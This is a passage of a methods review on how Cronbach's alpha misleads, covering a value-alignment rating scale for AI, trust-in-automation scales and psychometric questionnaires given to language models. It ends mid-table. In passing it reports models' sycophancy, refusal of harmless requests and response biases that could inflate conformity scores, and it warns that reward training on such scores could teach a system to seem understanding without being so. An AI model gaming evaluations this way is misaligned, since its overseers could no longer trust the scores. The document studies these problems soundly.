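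Cortina's invented tests had unrelated dimensions. These dimensions correlate, and Panayides found that alpha rose faster when they correlated more strongly.

Panayides also argues that an alpha above about .90 can be a bad sign. He gives the example of a 33-item questionnaire about anxiety in foreign-language classes, whose alpha had ranged from .90 to .96 in five studies. Six of its items were near-paraphrases of each other. Removing five of the six lowered alpha only from .963 to about .954, so those five had added length but almost no information. The Wellbeing Scale, with its alpha of .97, could also have redundant items, and Singh and colleagues recommend checking for them.

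### How authors use alpha in science education

Researchers in science education often design a questionnaire or test with several parts and report one alpha for the whole, which Panayides did as a demonstration.

In 2015, four leading journals in the field published 69 papers that mentioned Cronbach's alpha, and 64 of them gave values. Of those 64, 44 called alpha a measure of reliability and eight did not explain what it meant. Authors called values from .45 to .98 "acceptable".

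Only a few papers claimed outright that alpha showed a single dimension. Howe and colleagues (2014) tested 11- and 12-year-olds on a course about forces, which covered topics as different as flotation, friction and stopping distances. They took alphas of .67, .74 and .77 as "reasonable grounds for regarding test scores as lying on single scales". Vitale, Lai and Linn (2015) were slightly more cautious, concluding from alphas of .70 and .77 on a six-item test about graphs that the items at least partially measured the same factor.

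More often, papers leave the inference unstated. Tuan, Chin and Shieh (2005) built a questionnaire on motivation to learn science from six scales, and used factor analysis to check that each item belonged to its own scale. The alphas for the six scales ranged from .70 to .87. The alpha for the whole questionnaire was .91, higher than any of them, although the factor analysis had shown that the items formed six groups.

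A questionnaire on scientific imagination by Mun, Mun and Kim (2015) shows that pooling items from scales with low alphas can produce an acceptable alpha. Its twenty items form six factors. One covers feeling close to animals and plants, and another covers looking for new ways to solve a problem. The researchers regarded an alpha above .70 as acceptable. None of the alphas they published for the six factors, or for the three broader components that the factors make up, reached that level. The alpha for all twenty items together was .79.

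Heddy and Sinatra (2013) surveyed students' emotions while they learned about evolution. The items covered enjoyment, hope, pride, anger, anxiety, shame, hopelessness and boredom. They reported an alpha of .97 for the whole survey, which they called excellent, but no separate alphas for the eight emotions.

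## A scale on which people rate an AI system's value alignment

Hegemann, Villa and colleagues (2026) introduced the Perceived Value Alignment Scale (PVAS) in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. People use it to rate an AI system, whereas most questionnaires in the previous section ask people about themselves. They watch or read an interaction with the system, then rate their agreement with 13 statements about the system on a five-point scale. The overall score is meant to show how well the system seems to fit the rater's values.

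Like the invented scale, the PVAS has two components, and each has an alpha of about .90. But one component has only negatively worded items and the other has only positively worded items, so the split could come partly from the wording.

### From 1,429 items to 13

Hegemann and colleagues started with 1,429 items from earlier studies and cut them to 274. Seven experts rated how relevant each one was to perceived value alignment, and the researchers kept the 106 with an average rating above the midpoint. A sample of 601 people in the US and UK (607 according to the abstract) each saw one of six scenarios and rated the system in it on all 106 items. The systems were an autonomous car, a household robot, a photo editor, a travel-planning chatbot, a chatbot with harmful ideas, and a care robot that enforced someone else's health goals against its user's will. The researchers removed careless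 respondents, which left 518 people, and dropped three items that barely correlated with the rest.

The rules for choosing the number of factors gave different answers. The Kaiser rule gave eight and parallel analysis gave six. The scree plot gave two, because the eigenvalues fell from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third and then levelled off. Hegemann and colleagues kept two, reasoning that a large pool of overlapping items will always produce some small, unstable factors. That was a reasonable judgement, but a team that trusted parallel analysis might have built a different scale.

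They called the first factor Value Understanding. Its items are about whether the system understands what matters to the user, for example whether it "can put itself in my shoes". The second, Value Manifestation, is about whether the system's actions fit what the user wants. Agreement with one of its items, "led me away from what I wanted", counts against the system.

To choose the final items, the researchers rotated the factors while keeping them uncorrelated. To be kept, an item had to load at least .60 on one factor and at most .20 on the other. Of the 103 items, 32 loaded too weakly and 56 loaded on both factors, which left 15.

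This rule favours items that separate the components. In version B of the invented scale, the same kind of rotation gives each item loadings of .76 and .13, so the rule would keep all twelve items. If honesty and deference correlated above about .50 instead of .33, every item would load more than .20 on the other trait's factor and the rule would reject them all. The 56 items that Hegemann and colleagues rejected for loading on both factors may include the ones that best measured what understanding and manifestation have in common.

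The researchers tested the two-factor structure on a second sample of 259 people and removed two more items. One nearly duplicated another item, and the other, about whether the user can influence the system's decisions, loaded only .27 on Manifestation. A model with two correlated factors fitted the remaining 13 items well, with a CFI of .969, an RMSEA of .058 and an SRMR of .047. These figures slightly overstate the fit, because the researchers used the same data to decide which items to remove. They also don't report how well a single factor would have fitted.

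### What alpha would have shown

Alpha is .890 for the eight Understanding items and .905 for the five Manifestation items. Hegemann and colleagues give no alpha for all 13 items, but we can calculate what it would be if the two components were unrelated.

If the items are standardised, each has a variance of 1. An alpha of .890 from eight items then implies a mean correlation of .503, and an alpha of .905 from five items implies .656. If every correlation between the two sets is zero, the covariances add up to 56 × .503 + 20 × .656 = 41.3. Adding the 13 item variances gives the total score a variance of 54.3, so alpha for all 13 items is 13/12 × (1 − 13/54.3) = .82.

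That is the same alpha as version A, which also combines two unrelated traits. If the components correlate, as they probably do, alpha would be higher. A researcher who calculated only alpha for the 13 items would have no reason to look for two components.

### Wording as a source of factors

All five Manifestation items describe something going wrong: the system prefers a different outcome, or the user was disappointed or rejects what it wants to do. Researchers reverse the scores on these items before averaging them. All eight Understanding items are positively worded. The researchers dropped the only positively worded Manifestation item, which was about influencing decisions.

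Raters who tend to agree with any statement would therefore get high Understanding scores and low Manifestation scores. As with the reversed deference items in the invented scale, this tendency could produce two factors even if both sets of items measured the same trait.

Strongly worded items can have a similar effect without any such bias. *When Two Factors Don't Reflect Two Constructs* (Spector, Van Katwyk and colleagues, 1997) uses job satisfaction data and simulations to show that items differing in direction and extremity can form two factors even when there aren't two traits. For example, a rater who finds a chatbot adequate but unremarkable may disagree that it understands things as a human would, and also disagree that it led them astray. That rater would score low on Understanding and high on Manifestation.

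Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, tested the effect of wording with an experiment. They used the Need for Cognition Scale, the only scale that passed all four of Hussey and Hughes's tests. Its 18-item version has nine items worded in each direction. The researchers randomly assigned 1,266 students to the original or to one of three rewritten versions, then fitted a model with two factors. Here are the results for the original and for the two versions in which they rewrote the items to make the wording more uniform:

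| Version | Alpha | Correlation between the two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Original, half the items reversed | .88 | .56 |
| All items positively worded | .95 | .98 |
| All items reversed, using opposites | .94 | .99 |

The model split the items into the same two sets of nine each time. In the original version, the sets looked like two related traits, but when all the items pointed the same way, the two sets were almost indistinguishable. Alpha was lower for the original version, at .88, but few researchers would see that as a warning.

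Other scale developers have attributed such splits to wording. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which presents a scale for emotional bonds with AI, removed every reverse-scored item because those items formed a separate factor. However, *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* points out that removing them only hides the question of whether the trait has more than one dimension.

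Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the PVAS. *More than just noise* cites simulations in which confirmatory analysis rejected a correct one-factor model when 10% of people answered the reversed items carelessly. But Hegemann and colleagues screened for careless answers in both samples and removed 88 responses from the first. None of the five negative items contains the word "not", so raters can't have misread an item by overlooking that word. Screening would not remove people who read every item and still tend to agree.

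Researchers can sometimes estimate how much item wording affects scores by adding wording factors to the model. Vispoel, Lee and Chen did this in *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error* (2026), using 1,796 students' answers to ten items about physical appearance, five worded positively and five negatively. Alpha was .921, but a one-factor model fitted badly, with a CFI of .829. Adding a factor for each direction of wording raised the CFI to .966. The general factor then accounted for 85.6% of the variance in total scores, and the wording factors for 8.8%.

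This method can't separate understanding from positive wording on the PVAS. Vispoel and colleagues could assume that all ten items on their scale measured one trait, so they could attribute anything else the positive items shared to wording. On the PVAS, a factor for understanding and a factor for positive wording would contain the same eight items, so the model would fit equally well whichever name the researchers gave the factor.

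A developer could distinguish between the two explanations by including positively and negatively worded items for each component. New items might include "The outcome matched what I had aimed for" for Manifestation and "This system misses the point of what I ask" for Understanding. If the new items grouped by wording instead of subject, the two components would probably be an artefact of the wording. The answers to the original 103 items may already allow a rough version of this test, if the pool contained enough items of both kinds.

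Correlations with outside measures can also help. In *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, almost all the items split by the direction of their wording. The positively keyed items correlated at .64 with conspiracist thinking and the negatively keyed ones at only .22, and the researchers took such a gap as a sign of response bias. The PVAS components show no similar gap. Manifestation and Understanding correlate at .64 and .60 with trust in the system, and at −.54 and −.45 with finding it creepy. This is mildly reassuring about response bias, but it gives little evidence that the components are different traits.

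### The driving experiment

An experiment with 658 people provides the best evidence that wording is not the whole explanation. Some watched footage filmed from inside an autonomous car as it turned left across traffic. In one video the car waited until the oncoming traffic had stopped, and in the other it made a risky manoeuvre. Others read a chatbot's plan for a budget trip to London. One plan was for London, England, while the other was for London, Ontario, and ignored the request to keep costs down.

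The table shows how far apart the ratings of the better and worse versions were, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' means divided by their standard deviation).

| Comparison | Manifestation | Understanding | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and risky driving | .81 | .24 | .64 |
| Right and wrong London | .96 | .45 | .83 |

The way the car drove affected Manifestation more than three times as much as Understanding, and the 95% confidence intervals (.58 to 1.04 and .02 to .46) do not overlap. If both sets of items measured the same trait equally well, the effects should have been about equal.

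Wording effects could still weaken one set of items more than the other, so it is worth calculating how large they would have to be. The first step is to estimate the correlation r between the two component scores, which Hegemann and colleagues don't report. If both scores have the same spread, then

d for the overall score = (d for Manifestation + d for Understanding) / √(2(1 + r))

This gives an r of about .31 among people who rated the same car and .43 among people who rated the same travel plan.

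If a single trait explained both this correlation and the experimental results, its share of the variance in Understanding scores would be r multiplied by the ratio of the two effects. That is .31 × .24/.81 = .09 for the car and .43 × .45/.96 = .20 for the chatbot. An alpha of .89 suggests that random error makes up about 11% of the variance, so wording would have to account for the remaining 80% for the car and 69% for the chatbot. In Vispoel and colleagues' data, wording accounts for only about 17% of the variance in the sum of the positively worded items, judging by their item-level results. Wording probably mattered more in Zhang and colleagues' original scale, where a factor correlation of .56 would put its share at a little under half of the reliable variance.

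A single trait plus the effect of wording is therefore an unlikely explanation, although these calculations are rough. It is less clear that the second thing the scale measures is understanding. Manifestation scores changed more than Understanding scores in both comparisons, even though the chatbot's mistake was a misunderstanding. Statements about faults may be more sensitive to faults. Many people may also disagree that any machine "understands things as a human would", however well it behaves, so their Understanding scores would have little room to fall.

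A more convincing experiment would include a change that affects Understanding more than Manifestation. For example, two chatbots could book the same suitable trip, but only one would explain how it fits the user's priorities. If the explanation raised Understanding scores but hardly changed Manifestation scores, greater sensitivity to faults could not explain the result.

### What the overall score hides

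The overall PVAS score is the mean of the two component scores, so each counts for half even though they have different numbers of items. The overall difference between the two cars was .64, and it would have been the same if Manifestation and Understanding had each differed by .52. A developer who saw only the overall difference would not know that the problem was mostly what the car did, and might try to fix it with better explanations.

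For this reason, Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting the component scores alongside the overall score. They suggest that low Manifestation with high Understanding could mean that a system identifies what the user wants but lacks the ability or permission to do it.

A tendency to agree can cancel out in the overall score, an advantage of mixed wording that Schimmack pointed out. The component scores keep all of this bias, so a gap between them could reflect how a group of people answers questionnaires as well as what they think of the system.

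The article does not report omega hierarchical, a model with wording factors, or the correlation between the two components. The researchers must have estimated the correlation, because their model's 64 degrees of freedom are the 91 variances and covariances minus 27 estimated values, one of which is the factor correlation. They report heterotrait-monotrait ratios between each component and ten scales from other questionnaires, but not between the two components.

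With the estimated correlations of .31 and .43 between the two components, the 13 items would have an alpha of .88 to .90. The overall score's omega hierarchical would be only about .47 to .60, assuming that both components load equally on a general factor, so roughly half the variance in overall scores would come from what the components share. Manifestation would also correlate less with Understanding than with the reliability and competence scale of a trust questionnaire, where the correlation is .67.

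The missing numbers would matter more if developers used the PVAS to train AI systems, a use Hegemann and colleagues propose testing. Developers could, for example, have a model read a conversation and fill in the scale for the user, then use the score as a reward, though models have response biases too. The researchers warn that a system might learn to seem understanding without becoming so. The overall score would make this easier, because a one-point gain in Understanding offsets a one-point loss in Manifestation.

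### Trust and distrust

A similar dispute surrounds an older and much more widely used questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. It has seven items about trust ("I am confident in the system") and five about distrust ("The system is deceptive"). Jian and colleagues found correlations of about −.95 between trust and distrust and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one dimension. Researchers have therefore often reversed the distrust items and averaged all twelve.

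Spain and colleagues challenged this in 2008 with a factor analysis that separated trust from distrust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a 2023 survey, notes that researchers still usually measured trust in automation with single-dimension scales, most often this checklist.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the checklist on AI systems. Each of 1,485 people watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an autonomous vehicle, one behaving well and the other badly. A one-factor model fitted poorly, with a CFI of .887 and an RMSEA of .157. Separate factors for trust and distrust improved these to .952 and .103, though the RMSEA was still well above the usual limit of .06. Alpha was .94 for the trust items and .88 for the distrust items, and the two scores correlated at −.70. The researchers strongly advise against combining all the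 items into one score.

Alpha for all twelve checklist items would not have revealed the problem. Scharowski and colleagues' figures imply an alpha of .94 with standardised items, and it would still be .84 if trust and distrust were unrelated.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reported an alpha of .94 for the whole checklist in each of two studies with 270 people. It also found two factors and acknowledged that the reverse-scored items might be responsible for them. Yet it concluded that the checklist was fit to measure trust, partly because high internal consistency "suggests the items are measuring a similar construct". But Scharowski and colleagues' two factors would also produce an alpha of .94, so that value is not evidence for one factor over two.

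Wording is harder to rule out as an explanation here than for the PVAS. When Scharowski and colleagues' chatbot gave wrong answers instead of right ones, average trust fell from 4.57 to 2.00 on a seven-point scale and distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. The two changed by almost the same amount, as one would expect if they were opposites. The pattern was the same for the autonomous vehicle.

Scharowski and colleagues base part of their case on emotions. Positive feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −.32 with trust and .46 with distrust. This could be a real difference between trust and distrust, but statements may also correlate more strongly when both are favourable or both are unfavourable. In a thesis on this problem, Kam argues that how favourable the items are can mislead researchers in factor analysis and when they compare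 correlations with other measures.

Scharowski and colleagues accept that wording could explain their two factors, but they think there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. They give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. That person could score high on both trust and distrust, while someone who has never used a chatbot could score low on both. A single total would put both people near the middle.

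## Human questionnaires answered by language models

Researchers also give language models questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The alphas are often high, and some researchers take this as proof that the items measure one trait.

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 13 statements about product recommendations on Amazon. Five are about whether the recommendations are useful, four about whether they are easy to use, and four about whether the respondent will keep buying from Amazon. The researchers treated an alpha above .70 as "indicating that the items measure the same underlying concept". The alphas for the three sets were .96, .92 and .91 for GPT-4o, and .83, .86 and .83 for 248 people who took the same survey. The newer models had higher alphas than their predecessors, and the researchers counted this as evidence of better psychometric validity.

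The paper's test of discriminant validity found that usefulness, ease of use and intention to buy were three separate concepts. Yet GPT-4o's alphas and the correlations between its three scores imply an alpha of about .94 for all 13 statements together, so an alpha that high does not show that the statements measure a single concept.

The method of collecting answers is also a problem. Each model answered the survey 500 times. Changing the temperature or the random seed hardly changed the answers, so Li and colleagues started each run with a random answer to a random question. The model then answered the other questions in random order, each time giving the most likely answer based on the answers so far. A run that starts with a 2 may continue with low numbers simply because they fit the earlier answers. All 13 statements are favourable, so alpha can't show whether a model kept to an opinion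 or to one end of the scale.

A preference for one end of the response scale can't be the whole explanation. If it were, items from different sets would correlate as strongly as items from the same set, but GPT-3.5's scores on the three sets correlated at only .23 to .42. The sets contain no unfavourable statements, however, so we can't tell how large the preference is.

### Separating a trait from a response bias

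Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple model of how answers arise. The answer of respondent i to item j is

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is their response bias and ε is noise. The sign k is 1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both.

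Rescoring a reverse-keyed item replaces x with 2m − x. Putting the model into this formula gives

forward-keyed item: θ + b + ε

reverse-keyed item after rescoring: θ − b − ε

Rescoring makes the trait count in the same direction on both items, but it also flips the bias on one of them. If trait, bias and noise are unrelated to each other, the covariances are

two items keyed the same way: Var(θ) + Var(b)

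two items keyed in opposite ways: Var(θ) − Var(b)

Suppose a scale has twelve items, each with a variance of 1, and trait and bias together account for 60% of each item's variance. The table shows alpha for different proportions of trait and bias.

| What the 60% consists of | No items reversed | Three reversed | Six reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | .95 | .95 | .95 |
| Two thirds trait, one third bias | .95 | .90 | .88 |
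| Half trait, half bias | .95 | .87 | .82 |
| 15% trait, 85% bias | .95 | .73 | .35 |
| Bias only | .95 | .60 | −1.64 |

If no items are reversed, alpha is .95 whether respondents differ in the trait, in their bias or in both. If six of the twelve items are reversed and respondents differ only in bias, the bias cancels between the two halves of the scale. The total score then contains only noise, with a variance of 4.8, while the item variances still add up to 12. Alpha is therefore 12/11 × (1 − 12/4.8) = −1.64.

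If all the deference items were reverse-keyed, a single trait plus a response bias could produce either version of the invented scale. Equal parts trait and bias would give the correlations of version A, and two parts trait to one part bias would give those of version B.

### What 56 models did

Meyer and colleagues gave 29 instruments to 56 models, of which 46 were open-weight (anyone can download their parameters) and ten were proprietary. Five of the instruments were the trait scales of a 300-item personality inventory, and the other 24 were scales and tasks about risk taking. Tasks can have reversed items too. If the risky lottery is option B in one problem and option A in the next, a model that always picks B is choosing by label rather than by risk. The researchers counted each model as one respondent and gave it each item in a new conversation at temperature 0. For comparison, they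 used existing data from 20,993 people for the personality inventory and 1,507 for the risk instruments.

For each personality trait, they first correlated respondents' average answer to the forward-keyed items with their average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any rescoring. Differences in the trait make this correlation, ρ, negative, and differences in bias make it positive. Under the model, ignoring noise, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents.

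In people, the five correlations ran from −.69 to −.82, so bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variance. In the language models, they ran from +.61 to +.81, so bias accounted for 81 to 90%. Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". Five models gave every item in the inventory the same number, but without them the correlations still ran from +.55 to +.74.

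The alphas followed the pattern in the table above. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the average correlation between items was .61 and alpha was between .85 and .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −.52 on one behavioural task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 in people. A researcher could therefore largely predict how consistent the models' answers would look from the share of reversed items, with little knowledge of what the instrument measured.

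Many of the 29 instruments are subscales of the same questionnaire, so they are not independent tests, and the confidence interval around the correlation of −.95 (−.98 to −.90) is probably too narrow. But the correlation stayed strongly negative when the researchers varied whether the model saw earlier items, how they extracted its answers and the order of the response options. It was between −.83 and −.95 under all ten sets of conditions, and small and large models gave similar results.

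Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes the bias. Language models can misread the "not" that reversed items often contain, but this seems to explain little of the bias, because leaving out the negated items in the personality inventory changed the correlations between forward and reversed items by at most .08. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user by agreeing, doesn't explain the bias well either, because some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end.

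The bias was weaker in the more capable models. On the researchers' index of average bias, the proprietary models scored .23, the open-weight models .48 and the average person .09. The team tested only ten proprietary models, in April and May 2026, which is too few to estimate separately how much of their variation is bias. A developer who compares only frontier models may find less bias than in the full set. The trait would not necessarily account for a larger share of the variation, though, because frontier models may also differ less in the trait.

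The bias also changes the scores. The researchers calculated each model's profile twice, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reversed ones, and the two often differed widely. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by choosing which items to include. On a value-conformity scale where agreement is always the good answer, a model that tends to pick high numbers would look well behaved.

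Reversing half the items would fix this, but it would not remove social desirability, the tendency to give whichever answer sounds good. In these equations, a model that agrees with every admirable statement and disagrees with every shameful one is indistinguishable from a model with a strong trait. This problem is minor for an extraversion scale but more serious for a value-conformity scale, where the admirable answer is nearly always the conforming one.

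Serapio-García and colleagues (2025), among others, have reported that personality questionnaires measure language models reliably and validly. Meyer and colleagues want the reliability coefficients from such studies re-examined in light of how many items were reversed. That seems fair, since an alpha of .90 from a scale without reversed items is close to what the 56 models they tested produced for almost any subject.

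### The missing human factors

An earlier study, *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (2024), found a factor made of reversed items. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, about 400 times per model. One was the HEXACO-60, which has ten items for each of six traits. The other measured dark traits such as sadistic cruelty.

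In people, the HEXACO items mostly grouped by trait, although a confirmatory model with the six expected factors fitted poorly (CFI = .75). The language models' answers were much harder to fit. Factor analysis was impossible for GPT-4 Turbo because it gave the same answer to some items in every run. The confirmatory model produced correlations above 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 and never reached a solution for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis found factors for both, but the first factor in each consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits. A response bias would produce such a factor, because after rescoring it makes reversed items correlate with each other whatever they are about.

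Total scores alone would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4's scores on honesty and humility had correlations of −.22 to −.24 with its scores on the dark traits. These correlations are also negative in people, and Peereboom and colleagues point out that a researcher who looked only at total scores could have reported them as evidence of validity.

One weakness of their design, which they discuss, is that 400 runs of one model may be more like one person answering 400 times than like 400 people. If so, the traits would hardly vary between runs, and no questionnaire could recover their structure. Later work has mostly avoided this problem by comparing many models. Sühr and colleagues also found that models' answers lacked the human factor structure. Meyer and colleagues, whose data had one row per model, did not test for the human factors, but they found the same split between forward and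 reversed items.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) examined what structure appears when each row of data comes from a different model. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics including anxiety, religion, conspiracy theories, mindfulness, sexism and satisfaction with life.

They first reduced each questionnaire to a single score by weighting its items according to their loadings on its first factor. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 45 scores that has the largest variance. It accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the scores, and the second component accounted for 12.0%. Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 had a correlation with the first component stronger than .50, whether positive or negative.

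The first eigenvalue is 47.1% of 45, or 21.2. If a researcher treated the 45 scores as items and summed them using the component's weights, alpha would be 45/44 × (1 − 1/21.2) = .97. The Wellbeing Scale in Singh and colleagues' study has the same alpha, but the "items" here are whole questionnaires on anxiety, religion and conspiracy theories.

The 47.1% depends on how the researchers scored the questionnaires. They used the first factor of each one, which favours whatever differs most between models, so a habit that affects every questionnaire has a good chance of dominating the scores. The usual scoring rules might have given a smaller figure.

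To find out what the component reflects, the researchers had three raters who did not know the hypothesis judge the content of 289 items. Two properties predicted how an item correlated with the component after controlling for the other ratings. Items that attribute an inner life to the respondent, such as feelings and sensations, tended to correlate positively. Items that describe something socially desirable tended to correlate negatively, and this relation was stronger. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims human experiences and partly how favourably it presents itself.

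They also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed less on many items, including some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score built from the items on which disagreement fell correlated at .86 with the component. This fits the idea that models differ in whether they will claim such experiences as their own, though asking for a typical answer could also make models agree for more ordinary reasons.

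Together, the six properties that the raters judged explained only 22% of the differences between items. Response bias may explain some of the rest, since the study did not separate forward-keyed from reversed items. But a simple preference for high numbers would push nearly all the items in the same direction, and some items had strong positive correlations with the component while others had strong negative ones, so content must also play a role.

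A model's answer to "I would feel guilty about misleading a user" depends on whether the model will claim to feel guilt. Six items worded this way could have a high alpha because models differ in how readily they make that claim, even if all the models were equally honest.

### Alpha without any respondents

A questionnaire can have a high alpha even when nobody answers it. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses the text of a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 human values, such as humility and concern for nature, with three items each.

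The researchers turned each item into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers subtracted the average of the 57 lists from each list to remove what all the items have in common. Then they calculated alpha by treating each position in the lists as a respondent, and the number at that position in an item's list as the respondent's answer to that item.

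| Source of the numbers | Average alpha over the 19 values |
|---|---|
| Best embedding model | .77 |
| Four other embedding models | .57 to .67 |
| People in 49 countries | .70 |
| Random numbers | −.05 |

The values with low alphas in people often had low alphas in the embeddings too. For humility, alpha was .46 in the best embedding model and .47 in people.

Pellert and colleagues see this as support for the method. The correlations between the 19 values in the embeddings also resembled those in people, and a simple linear model using one set explained 55% of the variation in the other. A map of the values based on the embeddings showed roughly the circular arrangement that the theory behind the questionnaire predicts. They suggest that embeddings and human ratings draw on the same underlying meanings, and that embeddings could give a quick and cheap check of a questionnaire's structure,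 though they don't propose to replace human participants.

Their evidence supports that use, but it also shows that similar wording is enough for a good alpha, even when no one in the data holds any values. An alpha of .77 from three items implies an average correlation of .53, and six items that correlated this strongly would have an alpha of .87.

The same thing could happen when language models actually answer the items. Suppose each model computes its answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in an item's embedding, with weights drawn at random for that model. The covariance between two items across models would then be proportional to the similarity of their embeddings, and alpha would be almost the same as in the table. Each model would give similar answers to similar items, but those answers would be arbitrary because the weights are random.

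Two statements that describe opposite people, such as "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless", can also have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject. Subtracting the average brings out some negative correlations, but Pellert and colleagues say it is unclear how to reverse-score an embedding.

### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for survey participants. They describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person. Each row of the data then holds one simulated person's answers, and a researcher can compare alpha in the simulated sample with alpha in the sample of real people it imitates.

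In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models a survey that 263 employees in Lithuania had answered. The survey has 68 items in four questionnaires, which divide into twelve subscales. Each model received the profiles of the same 100 employees, with details such as age, education, job and sector, and filled in the whole survey for each employee.

Alpha was higher for the simulated employees than for the real ones in 79% of the comparisons, each of which covered one model on one subscale. The median difference was .05. But the subscales were harder to tell apart in the simulated data. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio was above the usual limit of .85 for 67% of subscale pairs, compared with 33% in the real data. The general factor's share of the common variance was also higher on all four questionnaires, by .08 to .12.

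The researchers attribute the higher alphas to the narrow range of answers, since the models avoided the ends of the scale. A narrow range can't raise alpha by itself. If every answer moved halfway towards the item's average, the item variances and the variance of the total would all fall to a quarter, and alpha would stay the same. For alpha to rise, the variance specific to single items must have shrunk more than the variance the items share. Another explanation in the paper accounts for this better. A model may apply one impression of the person, such as "hardworking", to every item that seems relevant.

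*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for attitudes to retirement. A model given only seven facts about each person, such as age, income and marital status, produced answers that were "internally consistent but undifferentiated". Giving it about 175 of the person's earlier survey answers produced more varied simulated respondents. Only these simulations reproduced an earlier finding about how knowledge, risk tolerance and attention to the future combine to predict saving, but they too gave fewer extreme answers than real people.

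Higher alphas did not mean that the factor structure was right. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the loadings of simulated and real employees with Tucker's coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of loadings have the same pattern. Because they matched the factors to maximize agreement, even unrelated loadings could have a high coefficient, so they shuffled the items 500 times to see how high it would be by chance.

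| Questionnaire | Average match | Average match by chance | Models that beat chance, out of 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 |
| Work engagement | .86 | .76 | 27 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 |

(Seven models had no usable factor solution for work performance, and two had none for each of the questionnaires about change.)

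Only the work performance questionnaire shows a clear match. Work engagement has the highest coefficient, but most of it could be chance.

As a baseline, the researchers also generated answers without a language model, using a statistical procedure that copies the distributions and correlations in the real data. The alpha of these answers for attitudes to change almost exactly matched the real one. The researchers argue that alpha describes the questionnaire more than the respondent, which fits the embedding results well.

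The researchers used a regression to predict work performance from attitudes and engagement. It explained 28% of the variance in real employees' performance scores when they fitted it to other real employees. When they used simulated employees to fit it instead, it predicted real employees' scores worse, on average, than assigning everyone the same score.

One of their findings seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues. On average, the simulated employees were only about a quarter of a standard deviation more inclined to agree than the real ones. In all 31 models the researchers checked, forward-keyed and reversed items correlated negatively before rescoring, as they do in people.

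Much of the disagreement probably comes from what differs between the rows of data. Meyer and colleagues compared different models, so differences in bias between models affected every covariance. Here, one model answers for all 100 people in a dataset. If it raises every answer by the same amount, the averages change but the covariances and alpha do not. The rows differ in the description given in the prompt, so a high alpha mostly reflects how consistently the model applies its interpretation of each description.

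## A questionnaire written for language models

Language models may do badly on human questionnaires because those questionnaires are about human traits. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, concluded that researchers can't use tests designed for people on models without adapting them. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote new items about language model behaviors such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests and hedging. Contreras's questionnaire is close to a value-conformity scale that models fill in about themselves.

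The questionnaire began with 300 items on twelve intended dimensions. Each dimension had 20 statements, such as "I end my responses with the answer rather than with a question", which models rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each dimension also had five scenarios in which the model chose one of four responses. In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation at temperature 1.0.

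### From twelve dimensions to five factors

Contreras ran an exploratory factor analysis on the first 15 runs of the 240 statements, leaving out the scenarios because their format differed. Parallel analysis, intended as the main rule for choosing the number of factors, gave 19. Most of these were small and hard to interpret, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. An item stayed if it loaded at least .40 on one factor and less than .30 on the others, which left 100 of the 240.

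These items no longer followed the twelve intended dimensions. Statements written to measure refusal, for example, ended up in four of the five factors.

| Factor | What a high score describes | Items | Alpha | Mean correlation between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapting to the user, engaging | 29 | .972 | .54 |
| Deference | staying within the request, withholding judgement | 26 | .974 | .59 |
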